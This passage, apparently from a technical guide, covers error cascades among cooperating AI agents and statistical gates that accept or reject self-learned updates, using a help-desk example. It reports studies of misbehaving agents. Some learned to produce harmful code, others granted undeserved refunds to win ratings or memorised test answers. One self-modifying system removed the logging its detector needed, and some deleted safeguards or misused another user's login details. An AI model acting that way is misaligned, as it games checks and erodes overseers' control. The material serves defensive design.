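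3. Calculate a, r and h. In a random sample of 300 tickets with 90 percent right answers, only about 30 are wrong, so a measured recovery rate of 35 percent could really be anywhere from about 18 to 52. The builder can narrow this range by adding typical wrong answers from the archive, as long as a still comes from the random sample.
4. On tickets not used to build the gate, compare never revising, always revising and revising selectively. Choose revision only if it wins by more than chance could explain.
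5. Without new evidence, allow one revision at most. With an outside check, allow a few, but stop when a draft repeats. If the model's verdict is unreadable, keep the first answer.

The comparison should also reflect how bad each kind of mistake is. A customer who gets a refund and then hears that it was a mistake may be angrier than one who was refused from the start. If spoiling a right answer is λ times as bad as leaving a wrong one unrepaired, revision is worthwhile only when a is below r/(r + λh). At λ = 3, the help desk's break-even point falls from 87.5 to 70 percent. Zhang proposes weighting harm in this way and adding the price of the extra model calls, but tested only the case where harm and repair count equally and calls are free.

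The rates need measuring again whenever the model, instructions, tools or grader change. A shift in the mix of tickets can matter just as much. When Reitich used one pair of rates to predict results for arithmetic problems of a single difficulty level, the predictions were off by 7.1 points on average, compared with 3.8 points when each level had its own rates. The procedure therefore treats each category separately.

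The nightly learner makes this harder, because it rewrites the agents' instructions at 2 a.m., after which the previous day's rates may no longer apply. Retesting 300 tickets takes about 600 model calls, one to answer and one to revise each ticket, which a shop with 600 tickets a day can probably run every night. If it can't, the corrector should revise only when an outside check provides new evidence. Whether reports of failed checks also improve the learner's lasting updates is a separate question, because a note the learner writes from them affects every later ticket.

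## Stopping errors and corrections from spreading between agents

The harm and recovery rates describe one answer at a time, but a corrected answer can make other agents change their work. Suppose the corrector learns from the carrier that a parcel arrived on Thursday, not Tuesday, and changes the delivery date on the order. The refund agent reads the new date and adds a €5 credit for late delivery. The credit changes the order total, so a reply agent sends a new receipt. The analyser finds that the receipt contradicts an earlier email, and the corrector sends an apology. One wrong date has led to four reasonable changes. Each job changed something different, so the limits on combined gain don't apply and version checks find nothing wrong.

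### Counting the corrections that follow from one

A cascade is a chain in which one error or correction causes further ones in other agents or jobs. Let m be the average number of further corrections that each correction triggers directly. One start then leads to m corrections in the next step, m² in the step after that, and so on. The expected total, including the first correction, is

1 + m + m² + m³ + ... = 1/(1 − m)

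The expected total is 2 at m = 0.5 and 10 at m = 0.9. When m is 1 or more, the expected total is infinite, although some chains may still end by chance.

Chains vary widely around the average of 10 corrections. If follow-ups occur independently at random, about 41 percent of chains at m = 0.9 end after the first correction, but the number of corrections per chain has a standard deviation of 30. A few very long chains make up much of the work, so m can be high even in a week with few corrections.

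To estimate m, the builder gives every change an identifier and logs it with the identifier of the change that triggered it, or "new" if a fresh fault started it. The estimate is the number of triggered changes divided by the number of all changes. If a month's log holds 160 new changes and 240 triggered ones, m is 0.6 and each new change led to an average of 2.5 changes, including itself. With 400 changes, chance alone can shift the estimate by about 0.08 either way. When m is near 1, even a small error matters, because the expected total per new change is 6.7 at m = 0.85 and 20 at m = 0.95.

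The log has to cover enough time to include rare triggers that have large effects. Suppose each ticket correction directly triggers 0.3 others on average. One correction in 100 also leads the learner to change a shared note, and each changed note triggers 40 ticket corrections over the next day. The notes add 0.01 × 40 = 0.4, so each ticket correction leads to an average of 0.7 others. But on a day with 50 corrections, there is a 60 percent chance that no note changes, and an estimate from that day's log would then be about 0.3. If the learner changed a note after two corrections in 100 instead of one, the average would be 1.1 and the expected total number of corrections would be infinite.

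### How a false claim spreads

A false claim can spread between agents because they read one another's messages and build on them. *From Spark to Fire* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) models this with three parameters. The adoption probability β is the chance that an agent adopts the claim after reading one message containing it, meaning that the agent states the claim as true or relies on it. The recovery rate δ is the share of adopters that drop the claim in each round of messages. Unlike the recovery rate in self-revision, it includes corrections from outside. The matrix A records which agents read which others, with aᵢⱼ = 1 if agent i reads agent j and 0 otherwise.

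If sᵢ(t) is the probability that agent i holds the claim in round t, then

sᵢ(t + 1) = (1 − δ) sᵢ(t) + (1 − sᵢ(t)) × [1 − ∏ⱼ (1 − β aᵢⱼ sⱼ(t))]

The first term covers agents that already held the claim and keep it. In the second, the product is the chance that none of the messages agent i reads persuades it, so the square bracket is the chance that at least one does. While few agents hold the claim, all the s values are small and the equation simplifies to

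sᵢ(t + 1) ≈ (1 − δ) sᵢ(t) + β Σⱼ aᵢⱼ sⱼ(t)

If every agent reads k others and all have the same small probability s, the sum is k × s. The matrix then simply multiplies by k, and k is its largest eigenvalue. In an uneven network, the largest eigenvalue in absolute value, written ρ(A), takes the place of k. The claim's early growth factor per round is therefore 1 − δ + βρ(A), and the claim grows if

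βρ(A) > δ

A network of five agents that all read one another has a largest eigenvalue, ρ(A), of 4. With β = 0.1 and δ = 0.3, the growth factor is 0.7 + 0.4 = 1.1, so the claim's reach doubles in about seven rounds. If each agent reads only two others, the factor is 0.7 + 0.2 = 0.9 and the claim dies out. The ratio βρ(A)/δ plays the same role as m. An agent that adopts the claim keeps it for 1/δ rounds on average, and in that time persuades about 1.3 others in the first network and 0.7 in the second.

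A one-way chain, in which each agent reads only the one before it, has an eigenvalue of 0, so the condition for growth never holds. But the claim can still reach the last agent, which may be the one that pays refunds. If each agent passes the claim on with a probability of 0.9, it reaches the fifth agent, after four handovers, in 66 percent of cases.

Shared memory can turn such a chain into a loop. If the last agent's tickets feed a note that the first agent reads, the eigenvalue rises to 1 and the claim grows whenever β exceeds δ. A learner that reads every agent's tickets and writes notes for all of them is a hub, and with n agents around it, the eigenvalue is √n, or 3 for nine agents.

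### Tests with planted claims

Xie and colleagues fitted β and δ to groups of five agents over five rounds. They planted a meaningless codeword and counted an agent as having adopted it if the agent's output contained it exactly. The eigenvalues in the table follow from which agents read which others.

| Who reads whom | Eigenvalue | Fitted β | Fitted δ | Agents with the codeword at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
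| One-way chain | 0 | 0.92 | 0.005 | 92% |
| One hub and four others, both ways | 2 | 0.67 | 0 | 100% |
| Everyone reads everyone | 4 | 0.37 | 0.025 | 98% |

The chain passed the codeword to nearly every agent even though the chain's eigenvalue is 0. The fitted β also fell as agents read more messages, so halving the number of links may not halve the spread. These values are rough because each pair comes from only four points on a curve. Agents also have no reason to reject a codeword. Xie and colleagues call their condition a heuristic, not a calibrated predictor.

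They next tested a meaningful claim, an outdated notice that a data source had moved. They put it in the first agent's instructions in six frameworks, which are software packages for building groups of agents. Each group had three or four agents. In five frameworks every agent ended up relying on the notice, and in the sixth, LangChain, 89 percent did. Several groups included a reviewer, but that didn't reliably stop the spread. The help desk's learner also edits the agents' instructions, so an error it introduces there could spread in the same way.

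In the two frameworks with a central coordinator, an error that began with the coordinator reached all the agents. An error that began with an ordinary worker reached only 10 percent of them in LangGraph and 16 percent in CrewAI.

Other experiments disagree on whether a single β can describe how agents respond. In *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks*, Niu, Shu and Zhao (2026) ran six copies of grok-4.3 on 36 invented tasks. About a third of an agent's readers adopted its false claim, whether it had two, four or five readers. The agent therefore directly persuaded an average of 0.67, 1.33 or 1.67 others, which is a measured counterpart of m. In the 12 tasks they ran to the end, the claim reached only 20 to 33 percent of the other agents. It didn't take over even when the average was above 1, perhaps because agents that had rejected the claim once kept rejecting it.

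Banerjee and Moghaddas (2026), in *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents*, found a threshold instead. They told an agent how many of its ten peers had accepted a claim, such as a forecast of the next day's temperature. The agent was unlikely to accept the claim until enough peers had, and then the probability rose steeply. For a plausible claim, it reached 50 percent with three expert peers, but took more than nine unreliable ones. With a threshold like this, the growth condition overstates the danger from one isolated error and understates it once several agents repeat the error. The experiments used small models with 3 and 7 billion parameters, so the thresholds for current models may differ.

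### Why late corrections meet resistance

Xie and colleagues say a group reaches false consensus when the share of agents that hold a false claim stays above a set level for several rounds. They argue that correction gets harder over time because later work builds on the claim. When they intervened at step 2, 4 or 6, the agents had already produced 1.0, 2.9 or 3.9 rounds of work containing the error, respectively. This supports their argument only weakly, because it measures how much work needed correcting but doesn't test whether the correction failed.

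Better evidence comes from studies that followed agents after an error entered the discussion. In *The Deliberative Illusion* (2026), agents discussed an issue through a shared, compressed summary. Only 12.6 percent of the discussions that picked up misinformation early reached a conclusion free of it. *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) tested three models in debates where some agents had received false information. Misinformed agents that began with a wrong answer ended with the right one in 10 to 36 percent of cases, depending on the model and how many of their peers had not received the false information.

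Removing the source of a claim may not remove the claim either. Banerjee and Moghaddas added agents that never gave up a claim. Once the whole group agreed with it, they gradually reduced the number of these agents to zero, but the group still kept the claim. *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks* (2026) studied agents with private memories and a shared searchable web, and found that false beliefs also persisted after the agent that invented them was gone. At best, countermeasures cut the share of false beliefs from 84.4 to 27.8 percent. Refuting the specific claim worked better than general advice to be careful.

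A group may choose the wrong answer even when some of its agents have the right information. *When Truth Is Distributed* (2026) traced true and false testimony through a group in which one agent lied. Of the agents that held only the true testimony after the first round, 83 percent had also picked up the false testimony by the second. Just 38 percent of those with only the false testimony picked up the true one, and fewer than 45 percent of agents with both voted for the truth. According to *Believed but Not Said* (2026), agents that still have the right answer often don't defend it, so a transcript can show more agreement than exists. The paper suggests recording each agent's answer privately in every round.

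For the help desk, deleting a false note is therefore only part of the repair. If a note said that the return period starts at purchase, open tickets and half-written replies may still rely on it. The learner should replace the note with an explicit refutation ("The return period starts at delivery; an earlier note was wrong"), and the corrector should recheck the tickets that used the false note.

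### Tracking claims between agents

Xie and colleagues also built software that intercepts each message before other agents can read it:

1. A language model splits the message into single claims.
2. A classifier compares each claim with those that the software has already confirmed. Claims that follow from them pass, and claims that contradict them fail.
3. Any other claim is uncertain. Depending on the mode, the software labels it as unverified and passes it on, checks it only if it comes from a hub, or always checks it. The check uses a knowledge base and a language model.
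4. If a claim fails, the software returns the message to the sender with the conflicting evidence and asks for a new version. After a fixed number of attempts, it removes whatever still fails and sends the rest.

The software never adds unverified claims to the confirmed ones, no matter how often agents repeat them. The researchers tested it in three frameworks by planting one false claim per run.

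| Treatment of uncertain claims | Final products free of the planted claim | Tokens per usable result | Seconds per usable result |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tracking; agents review their own messages | 32% | 12,700 | 92 |
| Label and pass on | 89% | 21,200 | 150 |
| Check those from hubs | 93% | 30,800 | 180 |
| Check all | 94% | 57,600 | 218 |

These figures are averages, and the worst combination of framework, mode and message reached only 58 percent. Tracking may also help less against accidental errors in messages, because many of the planted messages imitated trustworthy ones, and in most settings plainly worded claims rarely reached the final product even without tracking. The outdated notice, by contrast, spread from an agent's instructions to nearly every agent, which suggests that a builder should check instructions and shared notes before checking ordinary messages.

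When the researchers left out the blocking step, which returns or removes failed claims, only 3 percent of final products were clean, compared with 2 percent without any tracking. An analyser that only lists false claims would therefore do little to contain them. Even without this step, the software used almost five times as many tokens as an untracked run.

Tracking also slowed the spread without ending it. In LangGraph, the fitted β fell from 0.42 to 0.07 in the cheapest mode, and the share of agents with the claim fell from 80 to 18 percent. But the fitted recovery rate was zero, so the claim would still grow by about 12 percent per round under Xie and colleagues' condition. That makes little difference in a short task, but could matter in a memory that agents use for months. The method also needs a correct knowledge base. The shop could use its refund policy and the carrier's records,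 but neither would show whether customers prefer short replies.

### A study in which errors shrank

Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Cascade*, seem to have found the opposite. They ran 500 chains, half with two agents and half with three, on questions about ten topics such as DNA and the Roman Empire. Each agent received the original question and all the earlier answers, then wrote its own. In the three-agent chains, a score for unsupported claims fell from 0.422 in the first answer to 0.272 in the last.

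The tasks partly explain the contrast. A model can use its training to recognise a mistake about DNA, but not to determine whether a company has moved its data. Jamshidi and colleagues also showed their agents the original question again at every step and ran each chain only once, so no answer returned to an earlier agent.

Errors probably also spread more when they are planted. The 500 chains contained only the models' own mistakes, which the next model may not share, whereas Xie and colleagues planted a claim with the authority of an instruction. In *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Jamshidi, 2026), which has the same first author as the 500-chain study, six agents exchanged answers for five rounds. The rate of false claims fell to 0.94 times its initial value when no false claims were planted, and rose to 1.28 times when one agent introduced them in the first round.

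The two cascade studies also measure different things. Xie and colleagues count the agents that adopt a single claim, while Jamshidi and colleagues average over all the claims in an answer. Suppose the first answer contains ten claims, four of them false, and later agents drop three of the false claims but keep the fourth. The false share falls from 40 to 14 percent, even though the fourth false claim has spread to every agent.

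A lower score can also come from agents leaving things out. When Jamshidi and colleagues matched claims between consecutive answers, they found that later agents corrected or weakened 54.6 percent of them and made 7.3 percent worse. In another 15.2 percent of cases, the agents deleted a claim or spoiled a correct one. Factual accuracy fell from 0.789 to 0.769 along the three-agent chains. A single model that could consult documents reached 0.815.

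The choice of models also explains some of the improvement. GPT-5.3's average score equals the average of all first answers, and LLaMA-3-70B's equals the average of all third answers. GPT-5.3 therefore almost certainly always went first in the main runs and LLaMA always third, so position and model changed together. In a separate test of different orders, chains ending with LLaMA scored 0.263 and 0.271 (lower is better), and those ending with GPT-5.3 scored 0.326 and 0.338. GPT-5.3 still did better in last place than in first, where it averaged 0.418, so reading earlier answers does seem to have helped.

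The studies are therefore compatible. Passing work along a chain of agents can remove mistakes that the next agent can recognise, but it does little to stop a plausible false claim that can only be checked against the shop's own records.

### Limiting the spread

The simplest measure is to let fewer agents read each claim. The help desk could load delivery notes only for agents that handle deliveries, so that a false note never reaches the refund agent. However, agents that check one another's answers become less accurate when they see fewer of them. Niu and colleagues calculate that if each agent is right 65 percent of the time and all err independently, an agent must compare its answer with 16 others to be right 90 percent of the time by majority vote. The arrangement of the remaining links also affects how far a claim spreads. In Banerjee and Moghaddas's simulations, a claim reached 67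 percent of agents in tightly knit groups and 43 percent in random networks with the same number of links per agent, because members of a tightly knit group hear the claim repeatedly from several others.

Storing the source of each claim stops repetition from counting as evidence. Suppose 30 tickets state that parcels to Norway take nine days, and all 30 reply agents took this from the same note. Without stored sources, the learner counts 30 confirmations and strengthens the note. With stored sources, it can trace all 30 to the note itself, so it has no new evidence. This breaks the loop from memory to tickets and back. *Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends keeping such records and cross-checking between agents. Ordinary code should attach the source, such as a ticket number, carrier record or note name, because a model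 may invent one. If a source later proves wrong, the records show which notes and tickets depend on it.

Checks are most useful at hubs. Xie and colleagues got almost the same protection from checking only the hubs' uncertain claims as from checking everything, while using about half the tokens. At the help desk, the hub is the shared memory, so the learner's draft should be checked before agents load it. Like a grader, the check needs outside facts, such as the carrier's delivery times for Norway.

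The builder can limit chains of corrections by capping the number of changes that follow from one fault. Every change carries the identifier of the fault that started the chain and a running count. When the count reaches the cap, such as ten, the code stops making automatic changes for that fault. A limit per agent wouldn't work as well, because two agents that keep undoing each other's work may each make only one change an hour and stay under the limit. If each correction triggers at most one other, with probability m, the chance that a chain exceeds ten changes is 0.1 percent at m = 0.5 and 35 percent at m = 0.9, so chains often reaching the cap is a sign that m is too high.

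A cap can leave a case half repaired, with the credit paid but the old receipt still in the customer's inbox. The code should therefore mark the case as unfinished and log the blocked change. Otherwise the log would contain only the changes the cap allowed, and the next estimate of m would be too low.

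## Accepting or rejecting what the system learns

The acceptance gate, rather than the support manager, tests the learner's draft before any agent loads it. Several experiments show what can happen when a system learns without such a gate.

### What agents learned without a gate

Shao and colleagues had a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B spend three rounds on ordinary software problems and write down strategies from its attempts. They then asked it for harmful code. Without its notes, the agent refused 99.4 percent of the requests and produced harmful code for 0.6 percent. With the notes in its prompt, it refused 54.4 percent and produced harmful code for 20.6 percent. These figures can't show whether particular notes caused the change or whether any long block of coding advice would have had the same effect.

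They also gave seven models hand-written memories of past cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, with the feedback each action had received. In an average of 71.8 percent of cases, the models then chose an action that had received good feedback before but harmed the user or the company. One medical agent, for example, told a user who had been shot to take deep breaths. Without the memories, the models never chose such actions.

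In a longer simulation, a service agent handled 100 rounds of customer contacts and answered ten test queries after every tenth round. Its behaviour was stable until round 50 and had collapsed by round 60. In between, it had granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating and concluded that refunds earn high ratings. The rating accurately reflected the customer's satisfaction but didn't show whether the shop owed the money. The agent learned from a single ticket to please customers at the shop's expense, so a builder can't count on a gradual decline as a warning.

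Shao and colleagues also tested simple remedies for memory, workflow and model weights.

| What the system changed | Measure | Before | After | With the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | Refusals of harmful coding requests | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9%, after a reminder that memories are for reference only |
| Workflow | Refusals of harmful coding requests | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1%, after a safety instruction for the step that picks an answer |
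| Model weights | Safe answers | Higher | 59.5% | 62.8%, after extra safety training |

The new workflow generated three answers and picked one, favouring detail. This seemed harmless, but the most detailed answer to a harmful request can be the most harmful. Self-training reduced safety gradually, whereas the change in the refund simulation was sudden.

In the tool tests, eight models attempted 25 pairs of tasks. In the first task of each pair, the agent could build a tool, and in the second it could reuse that tool where security mattered. On average, 65.5 percent of the second tasks ended unsafely. (The paper's introduction gives the figure as "over 76%", but that is the worst model's rate.) When agents considered adopting public code with hidden malicious parts, the most cautious model refused only 7.3 percent of the time. An instruction to check for safety first raised that to 69 percent.

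*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the memory and tool tests with 11 newer models, and some of its researchers had worked on the first study. With memories loaded, ten of the 11 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, acted unsafely in at least nine of the ten customer service cases. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never acted unsafely in any of the four fields, so the effect isn't inevitable. A reminder in the prompt cut GPT-5.2's unsafe rate in sales from 100 percent to zero but left it at 100 percent in customer service, and two other models got worse in sales. A single language model judged all the answers, and the percentages are rough because each field had only ten cases.

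Newer models have since replaced all the leading ones in both studies. The results show that learning can make a previously safe agent less safe, but a builder has to measure how large the effect is in a current model.

### Whether an edit repairs the failure that prompted it

A gate would matter less if learners reliably fixed what they set out to fix. He (2026), in *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?*, tested this on the public logs of the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system in which coding agents rewrite their own code. It keeps an archive of agents and repeats five steps:

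1. It picks a parent from the archive, favouring agents with high scores and few earlier offspring.
2. It usually picks at random one of the tasks that the parent failed.
3. A reasoning model reads the log of that failure and proposes a general improvement.
4. The parent implements the proposal in its own code, which produces a new agent.
5. If the new agent works, it attempts ten test tasks, and 50 or 60 more if it does well. It can then join the archive and become a parent itself.

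The system drew the failed task at random, so He could compare it fairly with the parent's other failures. Across 145 edits, the new agent solved the task that had prompted the edit 8.3 percent of the time, and the other failures 11.6 percent of the time. The difference could be due to chance, but the test would very probably have detected an advantage of eight percentage points or more for the prompting task. The failure logs may still have been useful, because an edit that helps with all failures equally would show no such advantage. Three times, different failures led to the same proposal, which was to let the agent change a range of lines instead of rewriting whole files.

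Out of 58 tasks, a typical edit fixed about seven and broke about six, yet the best score in the main run rose to 50 percent. A simulation of the run used the system's own rules for choosing parents and admitting agents, with edits whose true effects varied but averaged zero. Its median best score was 51 percent. In a version of the real system that kept every working edit and always built on the latest agent, the score started at 20 percent and never exceeded 23.3 percent. The simulation took its settings from the same logs, so it shows that selection could have produced the rise, not that it did. But if the edits are close to a random mixture of good and bad, the acceptance gate may account for much of the improvement, and a system without one may not improve at all.

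Feedback helped in controlled experiments by He, in which small models revised their own instructions. When a model with 4 billion parameters was shown a question it had failed and the right answer, its revision fixed that question in 52 percent of cases, compared with 27 percent for the other questions it had failed. But the revised instructions lowered its overall score by 19 points, because it then failed 31 percent of the questions it had previously answered correctly. Many of these losses came from revisions that rewrote a line about the length and format of answers. When He planted faulty rules in the instructions, so that many failures shared a cause, revisions raised the score by 5.4 points.

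A second study measured gains on questions that hadn't been used in the revision, and it didn't let the models edit the answer format. Showing a model the failure to be repaired, rather than a similar one, raised the repair rate by 20 points for one model and by an uncertain 7 points for another. Over a series of revisions, none of three methods noticeably improved accuracy when the starting instructions were sound, but all three gained 13 to 15 points when the instructions contained one planted faulty rule. An agent that queried a fictional shop's database improved even without planted faults, because many of its errors came from the same misuse of the database.

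The help desk's learner should therefore wait until the analyser has found several failures with a common cause, and ordinary code should control the format of replies.

### How a weak gate fails

Suppose the gate runs the old and new instructions on 60 difficult tickets, of which the agents handle about half correctly, and accepts the new instructions if they score higher. The standard error of each score is √(0.5 × 0.5/60), or 6.5 points. If the two evaluations are independent, the standard error of their difference is √2 times as large, or about 9 points. If an edit lowers the true success rate by 2 points, the expected difference is only 0.22 standard errors below zero. The gate would accept that edit about 41 percent of the time if we ignore ties, or 38 percent if we count ties as rejections.

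A gate can use more tickets, or compare results ticket by ticket so that neither set of instructions is tested on easier tickets. It can also require a minimum gain. The table ignores ties and assumes that an edit changes the result on 22 percent of tickets, as He's typical edit does.

| Gate | Standard error | Accepts an edit that costs 2 points | Accepts a useless edit | Accepts an edit that gains 5 points |
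|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 tickets, separate evaluations | 9.1 points | 41% | 50% | 71% |
| 600 tickets, separate evaluations | 2.9 points | 24% | 50% | 96% |
| 60 tickets, compared one by one | 6.1 points | 37% | 50% | 79% |
| 600 tickets, compared one by one | 1.9 points | 15% | 50% | 99% |
| 60 tickets, one by one, gain above 10 points | 6.1 points | 2% | 5% | 21% |
| 600 tickets, one by one, gain above 3.2 points | 1.9 points | 0.4% | 5% | 82% |

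Without a required margin, half of all useless edits pass, however many tickets the gate uses. With 60 tickets, a margin strict enough to stop useless edits also stops four in five good ones. Only a gate that combines many tickets, one-by-one comparison and a margin does well in every column. It needs 1,200 runs per candidate, which a shop with 600 tickets a day can probably manage, but finding 600 tickets with reliable answers may be harder.

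Testing several candidates in one night makes the problem worse. If the learner drafts ten useless edits and the gate keeps the one that scores best on 60 tickets, that edit will on average look 10 points better than it is.

### Betting on the evidence

A builder doesn't have to fix the number of tickets in advance. ZayxShawn (2026), in *PACE*, treats each decision as a series of bets. The gate starts with a stake of 1, runs both versions on one task at a time, and ignores tasks on which both are right or both are wrong. After every other task it updates the stake E:

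E ← 1.5 × E if only the new version is right, and E ← 0.5 × E if only the old one is

The gate accepts the candidate as soon as the stake, E, reaches 20, and rejects it if the tasks run out first. If the new version is no better, each bet is fair or unfavourable, so the average of E never exceeds 1. The chance that E reaches 20 is therefore at most one in 20, no matter when the gate stops. A candidate passes after eight wins without a loss, ten wins with one loss, or 11 with two. The typical edit in He's work, with seven wins and six losses, would end with E at 0.27.

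ZayxShawn tested this on small models that revised their own prompts, using 40 tasks for the gate and 120 others to audit its decisions. When one available edit was a large real improvement, gates that accepted any higher score made about three changes per run, and 30 to 42 percent of those changes brought no gain in the audit. The betting gate accepted only the real improvement. When no real improvement was available, these simple gates still made 13 to 21 changes per run, and the weakest model lost 4.9 points. A paired test with a fixed number of tasks did as well as the betting gate when the improvement was large, so most of the benefit there came from requiring strong evidence rather than from the betting. Both tests can reject good edits. In *Masked Erosion* (So, Liu and Long, 2026), a paired test with 40 tasks accepted an edit that truly gained 7.5 points only 8 percent of the time.

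The one-in-20 limit applies to each candidate, so a learner that proposes one useless edit every night could get up to 18 accepted in a year. *SGM* (2025) therefore limits the probability of accepting even one edit that brings no improvement, and divides this error budget among the decisions. It also notes that a gate could meet the limit by rejecting everything, so a builder has to measure how many good edits pass. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) gives each edit a shrinking share of the budget. If each share were half the previous one, starting at 2.5 percent, the tenth candidate would need 25 straight wins instead of eight. Shares that shrink more slowly would require fewer extra wins, but any shrinking schedule makes later improvements harder to accept.

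*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (2026) proposes a looser target, which limits the expected share of accepted updates that cause an unacceptable loss. ZayxShawn tried a similar correction and found that it sometimes missed the one real improvement. The shop could tolerate one bad update in 20 for notes about tone, but the stricter limit is worth its drawbacks for notes about who gets money.

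### Why a test set wears out

All these calculations assume that the test tickets played no part in producing the candidate. But each result the gate reports reveals something about those tickets, and the learner builds its next draft on whatever passed. If a long series of choices depends on one test set, the scores on that set are no longer trustworthy estimates. Statisticians call this problem adaptive data analysis, and ZayxShawn cites 2015 work on it by Dwork and colleagues and by Blum and Hardt.

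Suppose the gate stores the best score so far on its 60 tickets, and the learner tries 100 useless edits whose results vary independently. The best score will then be about 66 percent, although the true success rate is still 50 percent. An edit that raises the true rate to 58 percent now has to beat that 66 percent, and will fail about nine times in ten. Running the old version again for every comparison avoids this inflated threshold, but the learner may still collect notes that happen to suit those 60 tickets and don't help with others.

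A larger test set only delays the point at which repeated use makes its results unreliable. The second study by He used three separate sets, one to supply failures to the learner, one to choose among candidates, and one to score the result. The help desk needs the same separation. Its third set should be a reference set of tasks with known answers that the system can neither change nor learn from. When the gate tests a change on this set, it should return only "accepted" or "rejected", never the tickets or the scores.

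Even one-word answers reveal a little about the test tickets, so the builder has to replace the tickets from time to time. If employees decide the right outcome of 20 randomly chosen tickets a day, the shop gets about 600 new test tickets a month. The builder must keep these tickets out of the learner's nightly input. The system still updates itself without review, because the employees judge only tickets and never see the proposed changes.

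### Passing the gate without being better

An update can raise a score without improving the work. The crudest way is to store the answers. In He's experiments, one model copied the answer to the question it had seen, "Answer: 11", into its general instructions. A gate that tested only the failed question would have accepted this update.

An update can also change what the gate measures. The refund note would pass a gate based on customer ratings, because it raises them. In another case, which So and colleagues recall, the Darwin Gödel Machine removed the logging that its detector of made-up results needed to find anything. The learner must therefore not be able to change the code that records and scores the agents' work.

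A less visible route is what So and colleagues call masked erosion. Suppose one rule tells the refund agent to check that the bank account is in the customer's name, and another allows refunds only to the card that paid for the order. Either rule alone stops a payment to a stranger. If the learner deletes the name check, tests show no harm because the card rule still works. Tickets may even be resolved faster, so the gate accepts the deletion, leaving only the card rule to stop such payments.

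One study used 411 improvement loops to test whether the gates that accept or reject updates would preserve agents' safeguards, mostly by proposing to delete one of four safeguards at a time. In one environment, the agents' notes contained another user's login details, which the agents were not supposed to use. Deleting safeguards there had almost no effect on success. Gates that accepted any higher score left five of six agents unprotected, while a paired significance test left none unprotected. In another environment, safeguards used up some of the few steps an agent had per task, so deleting them really did raise success. There, the paired test left seven of 12 agents unprotected with the main model.

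Larger samples made this worse. When one safeguard lowered success by 15 percentage points, all six agents kept it if the gate used 20 tasks, and all six lost it if the gate used 40. Forty tasks were enough to show that deleting the safeguard raised the score. More test tickets therefore help only if the score includes everything the shop cares about.

Testing for harm isn't enough either. One gate tested the agent on every harmful task in its sample and still accepted three safeguard deletions in a row. The final agent misused login details in 2.5 percent of runs with the original model, but in 57.5 percent after a switch to a weaker one. So and colleagues found two measures that keep backup safeguards in place. The builder can make safety rules read-only, or the gate can switch off each remaining safeguard in turn and accept the candidate only if the others still prevent harm.

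Read-only safety rules don't guarantee safe behaviour, however. GEPA, a widely used program that optimises prompts, kept every safety rule word for word in three runs, yet two of the three resulting agents misused login details when run on the weaker model. Most of the deletions in the experiments were also proposed deliberately, so the results don't show how often a real learner would try to delete a rule. Models that rewrote the text freely seldom deleted a rule and more often relaxed the checks inside it.

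### A gate for the help desk

These results suggest the following procedure for each update that the nightly learner proposes:

1. Keep the candidate apart. The learner writes a new version of the memory or instructions, and the agents continue to use the old one.
2. Check with ordinary code what changed. Reject the candidate if it alters the safety rules, the reply format, the logging or the gate, or contains text copied from test tickets.
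3. Test the target. Run both versions on the failures that prompted the edit and on other tickets with the same suspected cause. If only the original failures improve, the learner has probably written a special case.
4. Test for regressions, which are tasks that the old version handled correctly and the new one doesn't. Compare ticket by ticket, and count wrongly paid refunds separately from clumsy wording.
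5. Test for safety. Include requests that the agents must refuse and customers who are unhappy but have no claim to a refund. Repeat the tests with each safeguard switched off in turn.
6. Run a candidate that has passed so far on the hidden reference set, with a margin or betting rule fixed in advance. Count every attempt against the error budget, including slightly reworded versions of a rejected edit.
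7. Release the update to a random tenth of tickets, and compare them with the rest.
8. Adopt it, and record its origin: the tickets and failures behind it, the previous version, the language model, and the results of every test.

The refund note would pass step 3 if the target were better ratings. With the note, the reply agents would offer money to customers who had only asked where their parcel was. Step 5 would reject the note for this reason, but only if the builder had thought to include such tickets in the tests. A gate detects only the kinds of harm its tests cover, so the system still needs monitoring after it adopts a change.

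In step 7, a tenth of the 600 daily tickets comes to 420 a week. If about 10 percent of replies are wrong and the shop can establish the right outcome for every ticket, the difference between the groups has a standard error of about 1.5 points. A five-point rise in the error rate would stand out, but a one-point rise wouldn't. The release also limits the learner to one update a week, unless several are tested on separate groups of tickets. Updates that each pass can still cause a slow drift together, because losses below the margin add up.

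The builder should also test the gate by submitting a few known good edits and a few known bad ones. If the gate rejects all the good ones, the learner's nightly runs accomplish nothing. Because safeguards that work with one model may fail with another, the builder should rerun the whole gate after changing models, even if the notes stay the same.

### Auditing tools before reuse

Shao and colleagues suggested scanning new tools for weaknesses before storing them and having a model check them again on reuse, but they didn't test this. *Cumulative and Audited Guardrail Tool Evolution for LLM Agent Safety* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes EVOLVE, a system that does something similar. It writes small programs that check whether another agent's planned actions are safe.

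When EVOLVE meets a new kind of risk, one model writes a checking program, and another merges it with a similar program from the library if there is one. The system runs the result in a sandbox, where it can't affect anything real. A model called the auditor then looks for ten types of security flaw and repairs any it finds, for at most three rounds. Programs that still fail don't enter the library.

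With two of the models tested, the audit found flaws in more than 20 percent of newly written safety programs. After the audit, the share of flawed programs fell from 45 to 8 percent in programming tasks with one model and from 16 to 2 percent in financial tasks with another.

However, EVOLVE covers only part of the procedure for accepting changes. The auditor both repairs the programs and decides whether they pass, so a flaw it can't recognise survives both steps. A language model also measured the remaining flaws and could miss the same ones. Admission depends on the security audit alone, and merged programs aren't compared with the ones they replace, so a merger that made a program worse at detecting an old risk could pass.

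Yang and colleagues tested the finished library on 252 cases. A model classified 78.2 percent of them correctly with the library, compared with 62.7 percent without it. But EVOLVE had built the library from these same cases, so the gain may be much smaller on new ones.

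## Limiting drift over many cycles

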